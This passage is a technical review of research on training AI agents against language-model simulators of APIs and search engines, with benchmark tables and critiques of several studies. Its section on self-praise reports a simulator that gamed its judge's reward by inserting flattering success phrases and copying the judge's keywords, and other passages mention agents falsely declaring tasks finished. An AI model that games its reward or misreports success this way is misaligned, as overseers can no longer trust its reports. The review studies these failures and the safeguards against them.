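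Nearly half of the examples also appear in a second version that includes an explanation of how the API probably works internally. An OpenAI reasoning model wrote these explanations after reading the call, the documentation and the real response. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on both versions. Training on the explanations helped slightly, but the fine-tuned model's responses were usually closer to the real ones when it answered directly than when it wrote an explanation first.

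The researchers measured fidelity with BLEU, which compares short word sequences in the simulated and real responses on a scale from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to rate, from 1 to 10, how well each response followed the documentation and the request. The table compares MirrorAPI with the best of eight general-purpose baselines on each test.

| Test calls | BLEU, best general model | BLEU, MirrorAPI | Rating, best general model | Rating, MirrorAPI |
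|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known APIs, successful | 12–17 | 74–86 | 4.2–6.1 | 8.6–8.8 |
| New APIs, successful | 19.2 | 35.6 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| New APIs, failed | 13.6 | 89.9 | 3.7 | 8.3 |

The trained model's large lead on known APIs partly reflects memory, since its training set contains other calls to the same services. On successful calls to new APIs, its lead in BLEU is much smaller, and OpenAI's o1-preview gets a higher rating. Failed calls are an exception, probably because error messages on one marketplace share a few standard formats that a model can learn and reuse for new APIs.

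A developer can specialise such a simulator further. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned MirrorAPI on about 110,000 real calls collected by StableToolBench, then tested it on 200 others from the same collection. BLEU rose from 27.1 to 84.9, and the rating from 4.8 to 8.8. The fine-tuning hardly changed the model's rating on successful calls to new APIs.

Guo and colleagues compared whole environments by running three agents on 158 tasks whose tools all worked. The agents' success rates with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real tools, but they were considerably lower with GPT-4o as the emulator. The prompted emulator therefore made the tasks harder in this test, whereas a general bias towards success would be expected to make them easier. The researchers did not train an agent with MirrorAPI.

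MirrorAPI receives only the documentation and the current call, so it can't reject a booking because an earlier one took the last room. It also never learned to produce connection failures. *ParaAgent* (2026) addresses the second problem with ordinary rules that reject invalid calls and inject rate limits and network errors. A model fine-tuned on 241,949 real request-response pairs answers the remaining calls, and a cache stores its responses.

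### Learning from synthetic responses

Ren and colleagues developed GTM without any real tool responses. They had a language model list fields such as finance, divide them into subfields such as stock trading, and write tools for each. They then added tools from two existing datasets, for a total of over 20,000.

A language model then wrote calls and responses for these tools. Each pair had to be correctly formatted, have no contradictions between arguments, and include a response that made sense for the call. For longer interactions, the researchers grouped related tools and carried key facts forward from turn to turn. To create errors, they corrupted valid calls in four ways (a wrong type, a missing argument, an undefined argument or an unsuitable value) and added a matching error message.

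They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on the data. A larger Qwen model judged the output, and the table gives the percentage of responses that met every criterion.

| Type of response | Same model before training | GTM | Best general model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single turn | 90.3 | 95.5 | 98.8 |
| Multiple turns | 53.0 | 86.7 | 85.6 |
| Errors | 40.2 | 86.1 | 74.6 |

GTM's lead over larger models comes mostly from errors. The general models had at most 20 billion parameters and are now old. The judge had no real responses to compare with, so these scores show that GTM's output is well-formed and plausible, but not that it is true.

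GTM answered a search in 0.48 seconds on average, compared with 0.92 seconds for the real search service that Ren and colleagues used. Agent training sped up much more, from 661 to 105 seconds per step. Halving the search time can't explain a sixfold speedup, so most of it probably came from avoiding the service's limit of 40 requests a minute. The speedup would be smaller for a developer whose search service had a higher limit.

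The agents trained with GTM and with real search performed similarly when tested with real search. Both started at a score of 0.328, and the agent trained with GTM peaked at 0.418, compared with 0.424 for the one trained with real search. But GTM received the correct answer to each question during training and used it to write the search results, so the result doesn't show that a model with 1.5 billion parameters contains enough knowledge to replace a search engine.

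GTM did worse at simulating a document retrieval tool. Ren and colleagues had removed similar tools from its training data. The accuracy of an agent trained with GTM rose from 0.21 to 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed, while an agent trained with the real tool reached about 0.4. Using GTM for the first 30 steps and the real tool for the other 70 gave the same final accuracy as using the real tool throughout, but saved only about 15 percent of the time.

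A third test used a tool that compiles and times programs for graphics processors. The tool was too specialised for GTM, so the researchers fine-tuned GTM on recorded results. Training an agent with the simulator then took 5,518 seconds, compared with 61,003 with the real tool. The agent matched the speed of the standard implementation on 5 percent of the tasks, compared with 8 percent after training with the real tool. The simulator judged correctness with 96 percent accuracy, but only 298 of the test programs, about 12 percent, were correct, and the published figures imply that it rejected 86 of them. In reinforcement learning, each such mistake would deny an agent the reward for a correct program.

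Ren and colleagues also compared their invented tools with descriptions of more than 39,000 real ones and found that slightly more than 20 percent overlapped. The gaps were mainly integrations with specific platforms, such as Slack and GitHub, where a plausible guess is least likely to match the real response.

### Choosing the training examples

The services in EnvSimBench run as code, so Liu and colleagues could avoid both invented responses and gaps in the records. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 6,230 calls from services outside the benchmark. Of these calls, 1,000 failed, 1,000 succeeded without changing anything, 2,000 made simple changes and 2,230 made complex ones.

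The table gives Config Match, the share of calls for which a model predicted the whole state correctly. The last column shows the score of the best general model in each row, without extended reasoning.

| Stored changes | Qwen3-4B before training | Balanced training | Training on changes only | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| 1 to 2 | 40% | 58% | 60% | 50% |
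| 3 to 6 | 22.5% | 23.5% | 24% | 17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 4% | 12% | 32% | 28% |
| All | 29.5% | 45.3% | 47.5% | 42.3% |

Balanced training made the small model correct on 63 more of the 400 calls. Of those 63 calls, 48 don't change the state, so the model mainly learned when to leave the state unchanged. Accuracy on updates with three to six changes rose by one percentage point, and the trained model was right on 2 percent of updates with exactly five changes.

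The lead over the best general model is also small, at 12 calls, or seven if the general models use extended reasoning. The stronger argument for the 4-billion-parameter model is its similar accuracy at a fraction of the cost.

Training only on calls that change something gave the highest Config Match, but the resulting simulator matched none of the 100 real messages for calls that failed or changed nothing. It tended to write success messages where the service would return an error. If the hotel were full, such a simulator could correctly leave the booking list unchanged but tell the agent that the room was booked. This is more direct evidence than the robot videos that removing failed calls from training data can create a bias towards success.

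Liu and colleagues conclude that the mix of examples matters more than their number. Their results support the idea that the mix matters, but they didn't vary the number of examples while holding the mix constant. With 5,000 examples, adding step-by-step reasoning to the training data lowered Config Match from 35.0 to 30.3 percent.

Liu and colleagues also replaced a group of much larger models with the model in the process that generates EnvScaler's services. The number of services that passed the quality threshold rose from 191 to 204, while costs fell by over 90 percent. They acknowledge that this test is partly circular, because the quality filter and the model's training data come from similar distributions. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the services were better.

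### Training for simulation from an earlier stage

*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a much larger, three-stage training effort that begins before fine-tuning. The Qwen Team collected rollouts from its own servers and virtual machines, from public recordings, and from earlier agent training.

The first is continued pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from rollouts and from specialist material on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control. The specialist material matters because a simulated hospital system, for example, needs plausible medical facts. Many tool responses merely repeat the call, so the team reduced their influence. It measured the novelty of each response as

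$$\mathrm{Nov} = \frac{|W_{\text{obs}} \setminus W_{\text{act}}|}{|W_{\text{obs}}|}$$

where $W_{\text{obs}}$ and $W_{\text{act}}$ are the sets of words in the response and the call. Responses with few new words and a large overlap with the call contributed only 5 to 10 percent of their tokens to the loss. The contents of a file, most of which are new, counted in full.

The second stage fine-tunes the model to reason before it predicts a response. A general-purpose model wrote three candidates for each of 10,250 prompts. A judge picked the best candidate and discarded the prompt if even that one was poor, which left 7,094 examples.

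The third stage is reinforcement learning on 92,308 rollouts, with a method related to GRPO. A judge model compares each prediction with the real response and rates it from 1 to 5 on each of the five dimensions used in AgentWorldBench. The reward is the average rating multiplied by five, so it ranges from 5 to 25. For some examples, a program also checks the prediction and awards 0 or 25. The team combined the judge's rewards and the program's in a ratio of nine to one.

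Two simpler rewards worked badly. In one, the judge chose whether the new prediction or one from the untrained starting model was closer to the real response. This gave little information, and training was slow. In the other, the judge guessed whether a prediction came from a real environment. Training barely progressed, because a prediction identical to the real response could still lose when the judge had to choose between the two.

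The table shows how the full recipe changed scores on AgentWorldBench. The overall score also includes three domains with graphical interfaces.

| Domain | 35B model | 397B model | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 57.9 → 64.8 | 68.3 → 68.2 | 70.1 |
| Web search | 26.0 → 36.7 | 30.8 → 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Terminal | 46.1 → 54.0 | 55.3 → 57.7 | 53.7 |
| Software engineering | 47.6 → 65.6 | 64.4 → 68.5 | 66.3 |
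| Overall | 47.7 → 56.4 | 54.7 → 58.7 | 58.3 |

The smaller model gained 8.7 points and the larger one 4.0. On tool calls, the domain closest to the hotel service, the larger model did not improve and still scored below GPT-5.4. The team had relatively little data for this domain, 179 fine-tuning examples and 4,156 reinforcement learning rollouts, so the result may reflect a shortage of data rather than a limit of the method.

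Skills learned in one domain transferred to others. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on terminal data alone raised the terminal score from 32.8 to 47.0 and the tool-call score from 53.5 to 58.5. The team attributes the transfer to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. The gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may also have been learning simpler habits, such as returning only the raw output.

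### Self-praise in simulated responses

During reinforcement learning, the simulator learned to get higher ratings from the judge without becoming more accurate. It added phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predicted responses and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

An agent can mistake a sentence meant to flatter the judge for a confirmation from the service. Training could therefore bias an unchecked simulator toward reporting success.

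The Qwen Team used three methods to keep the simulator from raising its score with praise. The checking programs award points for correctness, which praise can't influence. The judge's instructions require an exact match for content that the history determines, so praise inserted there earns nothing. Software extracts the predicted response from between special tags before judging, so the judge never sees any praise in the simulator's reasoning.

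The tags can't remove praise from the response itself, so only the first two remedies can address the hotel example. The exact-match rule should catch an invented sentence in the text of a known file. It gives less protection for content the judge rates only for plausibility, and the checking programs cover only some of the data. The team reports that training with the combined reward was stable, but it doesn't separate the effects of the three remedies.

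### Whether a better simulator trains a better agent

Fidelity scores matter for training only if agents learn more from the better simulator. The Qwen Team tested whether they do on OpenClaw, an agent platform for everyday digital work such as scheduling, email and file management. The team created 4,000 simulated tasks from a small number of real rollouts by varying the starting conditions and the requests. It then trained two copies of a 35-billion-parameter agent, one with a general model as the emulator and the other with the dedicated 397-billion-parameter simulator. The simulator had not been trained on OpenClaw or similar environments.

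| Agent | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Trained with the general model, Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Trained with the dedicated simulator | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The dedicated simulator clearly did better than Qwen3.6-Plus, by 3.0 points on one benchmark and 7.2 on the other, and the team concludes that its simulator training is critical. However, the team built the simulator from a different model. On AgentWorldBench, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 50.8, the simulator's starting model 54.7 and the finished simulator 58.7, so about half of the difference in fidelity existed before any simulator training. Training an agent with the starting model would have shown how much the simulator training contributed, and training one with GPT-5.4 would have shown whether a strong general model does equally well.

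Dedicated training alone is also not enough. The same simulator gave little or no benefit on MCP tools when its prompts lacked the hidden state and control instructions.

### When a prompted model is still the better choice

Newer general models have overtaken at least the smaller Qwen simulator. In the test by Saban and colleagues, that simulator answered 14.5 percent of the items correctly and ranked 15th of 20 models, far behind GPT-6 Astra. A dedicated simulator from Patronus AI, the company that built the benchmark, ranked 19th with 5.2 percent. The test is somewhat unfair to the Qwen simulator because 725 of the 1,632 items involve games, mathematics or dialogue, which are outside its seven domains. The test also didn't include the larger version. Still, the smaller one scored below the median general model on 14 of 19 skills, so developers can't assume that a model trained to simulate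 tools will do so better than a general model.

A strong general model can also consult records without training on them. Long and colleagues used Trace2Env to do this with GPT-5.6 Sol. It got a terminal score of 64.9, compared with 57.7 for the larger Qwen simulator, although some of the test tasks also appeared in Trace2Env's records. A developer with 20 recorded rollouts can use Trace2Env immediately, but any of the training recipes above would need far more.

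Prompting a general model is therefore the sensible default for a service that has few records or changes so often that a trained simulator would soon be out of date. It also suits short projects. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), which introduced WMRL, uses the same underlying model as both agent and emulator, so nobody has to collect simulator data.

A dedicated simulator makes more sense when it will answer a very large number of calls to one stable service. Long and colleagues paid 4 cents per terminal response for plain prompting, so a million responses would cost $40,000 at that rate. By comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their 4-billion-parameter model on two graphics processors. The need for real error formats is another reason to train, because MirrorAPI reproduced failed calls much better than any prompted model did.

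None of the four projects reports training agents against the same model before and after it was trained as a simulator, with the same prompts and tasks. That comparison would make it easier to choose between a general model and a dedicated simulator. The projects also don't replay an agent's simulated actions in the real service, which would show whether a dedicated simulator keeps track of bookings over many calls.

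It is also unclear whether simulator training makes a model harder to steer. A model trained on thousands of real bookings could learn that the `notes` field never affects availability. But few real guests write that reception has approved a room in a full hotel, so the bookings may not teach the model to ignore that claim. Researchers could test this by sending bookings for a full hotel, with and without the claim, to a model before and after simulator training.

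## Simulated search engines and invented worlds

A search emulator has almost no state to keep track of, because looking something up doesn't change the web. The difficulty is getting the content right, because a search engine returns claims about the world. If an emulator's training didn't cover who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, for example, it has to make up an answer. The agent is also a language model, so it may already be able to answer from its own training and earn the reward without learning to search.

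### How ZeroSearch works

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, replaced Google with a language model while they trained agents to answer factual questions. The agent reasons, writes a query, reads five short documents and repeats this until it gives an answer. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x;\, \pi_\psi)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\pi_\theta(y \mid x; \pi_\psi)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x; \pi_\psi)\bigr]$$

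where $x$ is a question from the training set $D$, $y$ the rollout, $r$ the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the agent and $\pi_\psi$ the simulator, whose parameters stay fixed. The second term penalises the agent for drifting too far from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

A general model can write search results from a prompt alone, but the results don't read like Google's. Sun and colleagues therefore had a language model answer questions using the real search engine, and recorded its queries and the documents that came back. A judge model labelled a document useful if it contained enough information to answer the query, and noisy otherwise. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on these pairs, with the word "useful" or "noisy" in the prompt, so that changing the word changes the quality of the documents. The prompt also includes the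 agent's original question and the correct answer, to make up for gaps in the simulator's knowledge.

During training, the documents gradually get worse. At step $i$ of $m$, the simulator writes noisy documents with probability

$$p_i = p_s + \frac{b^{\,i/m} - 1}{b - 1}\,(p_e - p_s)$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the probabilities at the start and the end. The base $b$ is 4, which makes the increase slow at first. For agents with 7 billion parameters, the probability rises from 0 to 75 percent but has reached only 25 percent halfway through. The agent can first learn how to use the tool and later has to cope with poor results.

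The reward is an F1 score, which measures how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one:

$$r = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the agent's answer} + \text{words in the correct answer}}$$

If the correct answer is "Tom Dumoulin", those two words alone earn 1, while a ten-word answer that contains them earns 0.33. Sun and colleagues first tried exact match as the reward, but agents began to write very long answers to raise their chances of including the right one. (A strict exact match would have given such answers nothing, so the check presumably accepted any answer that contained the right words.)

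### Results and costs

The table shows how well agents with 3 billion parameters did on seven sets of questions after training with different search engines. All the agents used Google in the test. The costs cover about 64,000 searches but not agent training.

| Search engine during training | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.8 | |
| Prompted model, 3B | 29.4 | |
| Prompted model, 7B | 31.4 | |
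| Prompted model, 14B | 31.5 | |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 3B | 30.5 | $18 |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7B | 33.5 | $35 |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 14B | 34.5 | $71 |
| Google | 32.8 | $587 |

Fine-tuning helped at every size, and agents trained with the two larger simulators scored slightly higher than those trained with Google. But the lead was only 1.7 points, and switching from the default training algorithm to Proximal Policy Optimization changed the score by 1.8, so it seems fairer to say the larger simulators were about as good as Google for this purpose. They also had an advantage over Google because their prompts contained the answers.

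Sun and colleagues credit part of the result to the gradual increase in noise. When they held noise at 50 percent instead, the score fell from 34.5 to 32.6. But in the gradual run, noise rose only from 0 to 25 percent and, by the formula, averaged about 10 percent over the run. The agent with constant noise therefore read about five times as many noisy results, so the difference in scores could come from the order of the documents, their overall quality, or both.

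The savings depend on the price of a search. Sun and colleagues paid about $9 per thousand searches, but *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a cheaper provider that charges $1. At that rate, the 64,000 searches would cost $64, slightly less than running the largest simulator. The estimate also corresponds to one search per rollout, so the real search engine would cost more if the agent searched several times.

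### How far memory can take an agent

The question sets in these tests are old and mostly based on Wikipedia, so a language model may have memorised many of the answers. In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) relied entirely on the model's own knowledge by having the agent write its own search results. Trained this way, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 35.2 on six of the question sets without using a search engine in training or testing. The better of two ZeroSearch agents based on the same model family scored 34.0 with access to Google. The result depends on the starting model, since the SSRL agent averaged only 30.5 when training began from the version that had not been trained to follow instructions.

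A higher score on these questions can therefore mean that an agent has become better at recalling facts, not at finding them. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) tests this with questions about recent changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. An agent with 7 billion parameters, trained with a real Wikipedia index, could search for every question. It correctly answered 51.2 percent of those about changes from late 2021 but only 25.0 percent of those about changes from mid-2025. Some of the drop may be due to harder questions or to search engines' poor coverage of very new topics, but a likely cause is that the agent could rely less on memory for the newer facts.

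Practice on self-written results can still carry over to real search, but it doesn't always. When Fan and colleagues replaced up to three of the agent's own results with real ones, the score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 30.2 to 47.9, but that of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 43.1 to 35.5.

### False results and leaked answers

An emulated search engine can teach an agent false facts. One of ZeroSearch's published "useful" results correctly lists Tom Dumoulin as second in the 2018 Tour de France but puts Geraint Thomas, who won the race, third. The agent's answer would be scored as fully correct, and nothing would correct the error about Thomas.

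Two features of the training limit the damage. Sun and colleagues exclude the documents from the loss, and the reward uses the true answer, so an answer based on a false document usually earns nothing. But the agent's reasoning does count towards the loss. If the agent repeats that Thomas came third on the way to a correct answer about Dumoulin, training makes that sentence more likely too. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also warns that agents may come to believe plausible inventions, but it does not report how often this happens. Asking an agent about the invented claims before and after training would be a simple test.

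Giving the emulator the correct answer reduces invention but risks leaking that answer to the agent, as with Simia-RL's reference conversations. Suppose the question is where Clara Novello's father was born. With a real search engine, the agent may need one search to learn that her father was Vincent Novello and another to learn that he was born in London. If the emulator mentions London in response to the first search, the agent gets no practice in breaking a question into steps. Sun and colleagues labelled their training documents by whether they answered the search query, not the whole question, which should help. They report no experiment without the answer in the prompt, so the size of the effect is unknown.

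In some search tasks, the Qwen Team's simulator also has a reference answer. In its published reasoning, it identifies when a query is unrelated to that answer and checks that the results don't reveal it. The team doesn't report how often this prevents leaks.

A middle course is to give the simulating model evidence instead of only the answer. *DeepStress* (2026), a study of how search agents handle unreliable documents, bases its accurate simulated documents on reference texts such as Wikipedia paragraphs. The paper cautions that these documents may still be cleaner and less varied than real ones.

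### Invented worlds

The Qwen Team avoids the problem of false facts by making all the facts up. It built 1,000 environments, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows. Starting from real documents on a subject, a group of language model agents designs a fictional database with a similar structure and fills it with consistent data. Database queries then extract the correct answers, and a model writes a question to match each one. One environment contains a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands but phone models that don't exist. Automatic checks confirm that the invented facts can't be found on the web.

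The dedicated simulator acts as the search engine for this world and has to invent further details that are consistent with it. If 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030 in the specification, the simulator writes news articles and population records that match that number.

The agent can't answer from memory here, so it has to search. It is also less likely to mistake the results for facts about the real world, because they describe things that don't exist. But when the fiction uses real names, the agent could still pick up a false impression of a real company, such as a phone maker in the 2029 ranking.

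The team also wanted agents to read whole pages, not just the snippets in search results. It instructed the simulator to write snippets that "tease information without fully answering" and to mix highly relevant results with less relevant ones. To get the rest of the information, the agent has to call a second tool that extracts the text of a page.

The team tested the trained agents on WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 tasks that require collecting facts from the real web into a table. The item score measures how many cells are right, and the row score measures how many entire rows are right. Both are F1 scores out of 100.

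| Agent | Item score | Row score |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 34.0 → 50.3 | 13.7 → 24.2 |
| 397 billion parameters | 70.1 → 74.0 | 45.7 → 51.7 |

The smaller agent improved greatly without seeing any real search results during this training. The larger one had less room to improve and gained much less on individual items.

### The comparison with live search

The Qwen Team also trained the 35-billion-parameter agent with a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent trained in the invented worlds reached an item score of 50.3, compared with 45.6 for the one trained with live search.

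| Calls per rollout | At the start | After invented worlds | After live search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches | about 5 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
| Page extractions | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Both agents learned to search less often, but only the one trained in the invented worlds learned to read more pages. The team attributes this difference to real snippets, which often contain enough information that the other agent learned to skip the page. Skipping pages is sensible for simple questions but works less well on WideSearch, where a complete table may require details that no snippet includes.

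The lead of 4.7 points is therefore weak evidence that emulated search is better than real search. The two conditions differed in who wrote the results, whether the facts were real and how much information the snippets contained. The training questions must have differed too, since the answers to the fictional ones aren't on the web. Shortening the snippets from a live search engine would give an agent the same need to read pages, and an agent trained that way would be a much better comparison. The team didn't report that comparison or train a search agent in invented worlds with ordinary snippets. Training also lasted only sixty steps, and the agent with live search might have caught up in a longer run.

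The experiment supports the narrower claim that a developer can use an emulator to teach a particular habit, and that the habit carries over to the real web. Even the overall gain warrants some caution, because WideSearch scores can rise without any practice in searching. When the team trained a model of the same size only to predict how environments respond, with no tool calls, its item score rose from 33.4 to 46.2, about the same as the score after 60 steps of live search.

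### Invented worlds without an emulator

An ordinary search index can serve an invented world without a language model answering each query. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) generated worlds of fictional people with fixed rules and used templates to write an article about each person, which the index retrieves. A typical question asks for the sister of the friend of someone's parent, and a program computes the answer.

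Training on about 55,000 such questions improved all four models that Kabra and colleagues tested on all six real benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B's score on FRAMES, a set of difficult questions that need several Wikipedia articles, rose from 16.2 to 35.4. They also trained agents on the same number of real questions with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Those agents did better than the ones trained on fictional questions on benchmarks built from the same copy. On newer benchmarks their lead shrank, and for the Qwen models it disappeared. Fictional facts can be good training material even when no emulator is used, which makes it harder to attribute the Qwen Team's results to emulation.

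Kabra and colleagues also measured how much the agents relied on memory. They used *SynthWorlds* (2025), which provides matching sets of documents with real and invented names. It defines the knowledge advantage as

$$\mathrm{KA} = P_R - P_S$$

where $P_R$ is the score with real names and $P_S$ the score with invented ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, training in fictional worlds changed this gap from 8.0 points to −1.5, so real names no longer helped. They describe this as a general benefit, but for another model, Phi-4-mini, their scores show a slight increase from 7.0 to 8.4.

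Agents can still learn shortcuts when the rules are fixed. When questions included rare personal details, agents learned to copy them into a single query to find the right article, and they stopped breaking questions into steps.

*SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) falls between rules and live emulation. A language model writes about 3,600 documents on invented people and places once, before training, and an ordinary search engine retrieves them. A repeated search returns the same results, as with a cache. The agent has separate tools for searching and for opening a page. In tests on the live web, it opened 0.90 pages per question, compared with 0.07 for an agent that other researchers had trained on the web. Removing the page tool and returning full documents instead lowered its score on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks, from 42.7 to 35.9 percent, a difference of about seven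 of 103 questions. These results suggest that a suitable set of tools can also encourage an agent to read pages, without an emulator that withholds answers.

*SearchGym* also reports a large lead over ZeroSearch, but that comparison is unreliable. Its ZeroSearch scores for Llama-3.2-3B are identical to those published by Sun and colleagues, who counted only exact matches. A language model graded the SearchGym agents' answers, and it can accept correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

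*Qwen-AgentWorld* cites *LiteResearcher* as independent support for training search agents in simulated worlds, but the "virtual world" in *LiteResearcher* is a local copy of about 32 million real web pages with its own search engine, so no model invents the results. Qu and colleagues trained an agent with 4 billion parameters on 73.2 million tool calls, which would have cost $59,000 to $243,000 with commercial services. The agent scored 71.3 percent on GAIA, compared with 63.9 percent for AgentCPM-Explore, which is the same size but was trained on the live web. They conclude that local training matches or exceeds live training, but the two agents came from different teams and had different training data and methods.

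The study is more useful as a check on the page-reading result. Qu and colleagues removed the page that each question came from, so the agent had to find the answer elsewhere. The agent opened more pages per rollout as training went on, both in the local copy and in tests on GAIA. All the pages it read were real.

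## Training agents against prompted emulators

A developer can use a prompted emulator offline or online. Offline, the emulator writes complete rollouts in advance, and the agent learns to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning. Online, the emulator answers the agent's own calls during reinforcement learning. The same emulator error can do much more harm in one setting than in the other.

### Which errors reach the agent

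| Emulator error | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed response | A filter can remove the rollout | The agent reads it unless software repairs it |
| False booking confirmation | Stays in the data unless the filter knows the room count | Can earn a reward in every attempt that triggers it |
| Valid call rejected | A filter for successful rollouts removes many cases | Can penalise a correct call |
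| Different answers to the same call | Does little harm | Distorts the comparison between attempts |
| Response swayed by the agent's wording | The agent in training has no influence on it | Training can reinforce the wording |

A filter removes only the errors it can detect. Offline rollouts in which one model writes both the calls and the responses also contain few unexpected responses for the agent to learn from, because a model that has just written a `book_room` call will probably go on to confirm the booking.

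### Simia's fine-tuning data

Simia, the system by Li and colleagues, has an offline part called Simia-SFT and an online part called Simia-RL. Simia-SFT starts from seeds, which are existing rollouts. The airline and shop seeds are about 5,000 rollouts from a public dataset, APIGen-MT. For office work, the seeds are only 76 rollouts by o4-mini, each using a single application. The pipeline has four steps:

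1. A language model checks that each seed completes its task, reasons consistently and has the right format. Seeds that fail are discarded.
2. Software builds a prompt from the tool descriptions, the rules of the service, the output format and one seed as an example.
3. GPT-5 or o4-mini invents a new task and writes the whole rollout in one pass, including the user's messages, the agent's reasoning and calls, and the tool responses.
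4. Software repairs broken JSON, discards rollouts that call unavailable tools or that it can't parse, and adapts the agent's instructions to the target environment.

This turned the airline and shop seeds into 90,000 rollouts and the office seeds into 30,000. The check for completed tasks applies only to the seeds. The final step checks only the structure of new rollouts, so one with a false booking confirmation would pass.

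The table shows success rates on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench, where tools run as code on a real database and GPT-4.1 plays the customer.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 57.0 | 69.3 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.0 | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B before training | 25.0 | 48.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with Simia-SFT | 56.0 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 16.0 | 31.6 | 23.8 |
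| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the seeds alone | 22.7 | 48.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-8B with Simia-SFT | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with Simia-SFT and Simia-RL | 49.0 | 52.9 | 51.0 |

The 32-billion-parameter agent beat GPT-4o by 4.7 points and came within 4.3 points of o4-mini. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning added about one more success on the 50 airline tasks and one on the 114 shop tasks.

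Much of the gain over the seeds could come from having 18 times as many rollouts, so Li and colleagues also compared equal numbers of seeds and synthetic rollouts. The synthetic rollouts worked about as well as the seeds on office tasks and on a mixed set of terminal, shopping and web tasks, and better on τ²-bench. The office comparison is cleaner because o4-mini wrote the seeds and was one of the two models that wrote the synthetic data. The airline and shop seeds are older than GPT-5, so part of the advantage on τ²-bench may come from a stronger model writing the synthetic rollouts.

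### Later tests of the same model

Two other teams tested Simia's 8-billion-parameter model and found smaller gains than the reported 27 points. In *EnvACE*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 50.2 on the airline and shop tasks, close to the original result. But they measured 34.6 for the untrained Qwen3-8B, much higher than the original baseline, so the gain was only about 16 points. Tang and colleagues measured a gain of 3 points, from 33.5 to 36.5. The original baseline was probably too low, and the two teams' different scores for the trained model show how much these results depend on the test setup.

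Both teams also found that the model had become much worse at other tool tasks. Its score on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley benchmark fell from 39.9 to 2.0 in one test and from 42.1 to 1.5 in the other. Xu and colleagues found that its F1 score for choosing the right tools fell from 41.2 to 16.0 on a benchmark of financial tools. The model improved on the Berkeley tasks that require no tool call, which suggests that it had stopped making many calls it should have made.

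Emulation may not have caused the drop. Fine-tuning on 90,000 rollouts from two kinds of service could narrow a model's abilities in the same way even if every tool response were real, and a mismatch in call format might explain part of the drop. But the result weakens the idea that models learn general tool use from this data.

### The same model as environment and judge

In Simia-RL, o4-mini both answers the agent's calls and grades the rollout. For airline and shop tasks, the reward prompt contains the service's rules and the full conversation. o4-mini uses these to judge whether the agent understood the task, followed the rules, formatted its calls correctly and handled the responses properly. It should give a reward of 0 for a malformed call or a broken rule, even if the customer got what they wanted.

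Under the prompt for office tasks, the judge must decide whether the result would meet the requirements if all the actions were carried out, without relying on the agent's claim to have finished. This instruction guards against an agent that stops early and declares success, but not against a mistake by o4-mini. Neither prompt includes a final database or set of files to check, so the judge has only the transcript.

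Li and colleagues compared training in emulated and real environments on OfficeBench. They trained a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on tasks with one application and tested it on tasks with two or three.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Followed by reinforcement learning with real tools | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Followed by reinforcement learning with emulated tools | 64.7 | 34.5 |

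They attribute this to emulated error messages being more helpful. In one example, the real calendar returns a short, fixed failure message, while the emulator returns a message saying that the proposed meeting overlaps with a lunch break. The agent then changes the time and earns the reward.

The explanation is plausible because a useful hint lets some attempts succeed on a task where all would otherwise fail, which gives GRPO something to reinforce. The agent also kept its advantage in the test, where the messages were terse again. However, one example can't show that hints caused the difference. If o4-mini graded only the emulated rollouts, the two runs also differed in their reward. Adding the same details to the real calendar's error messages would test the explanation directly.

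The difference is small. The published scores are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, which would mean the agent trained with the emulator solved about two more tasks on one set and three more on the other. Both differences are less than one standard error. That agent also scored higher on three-application tasks throughout training, but the checkpoints all come from the same pair of runs, so they don't independently confirm the result.

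The emulator had each office task's data in its prompt, so the experiment also provides little evidence for or against the paper's broader claim that language models can simulate environments without such data.

### SynthAgent

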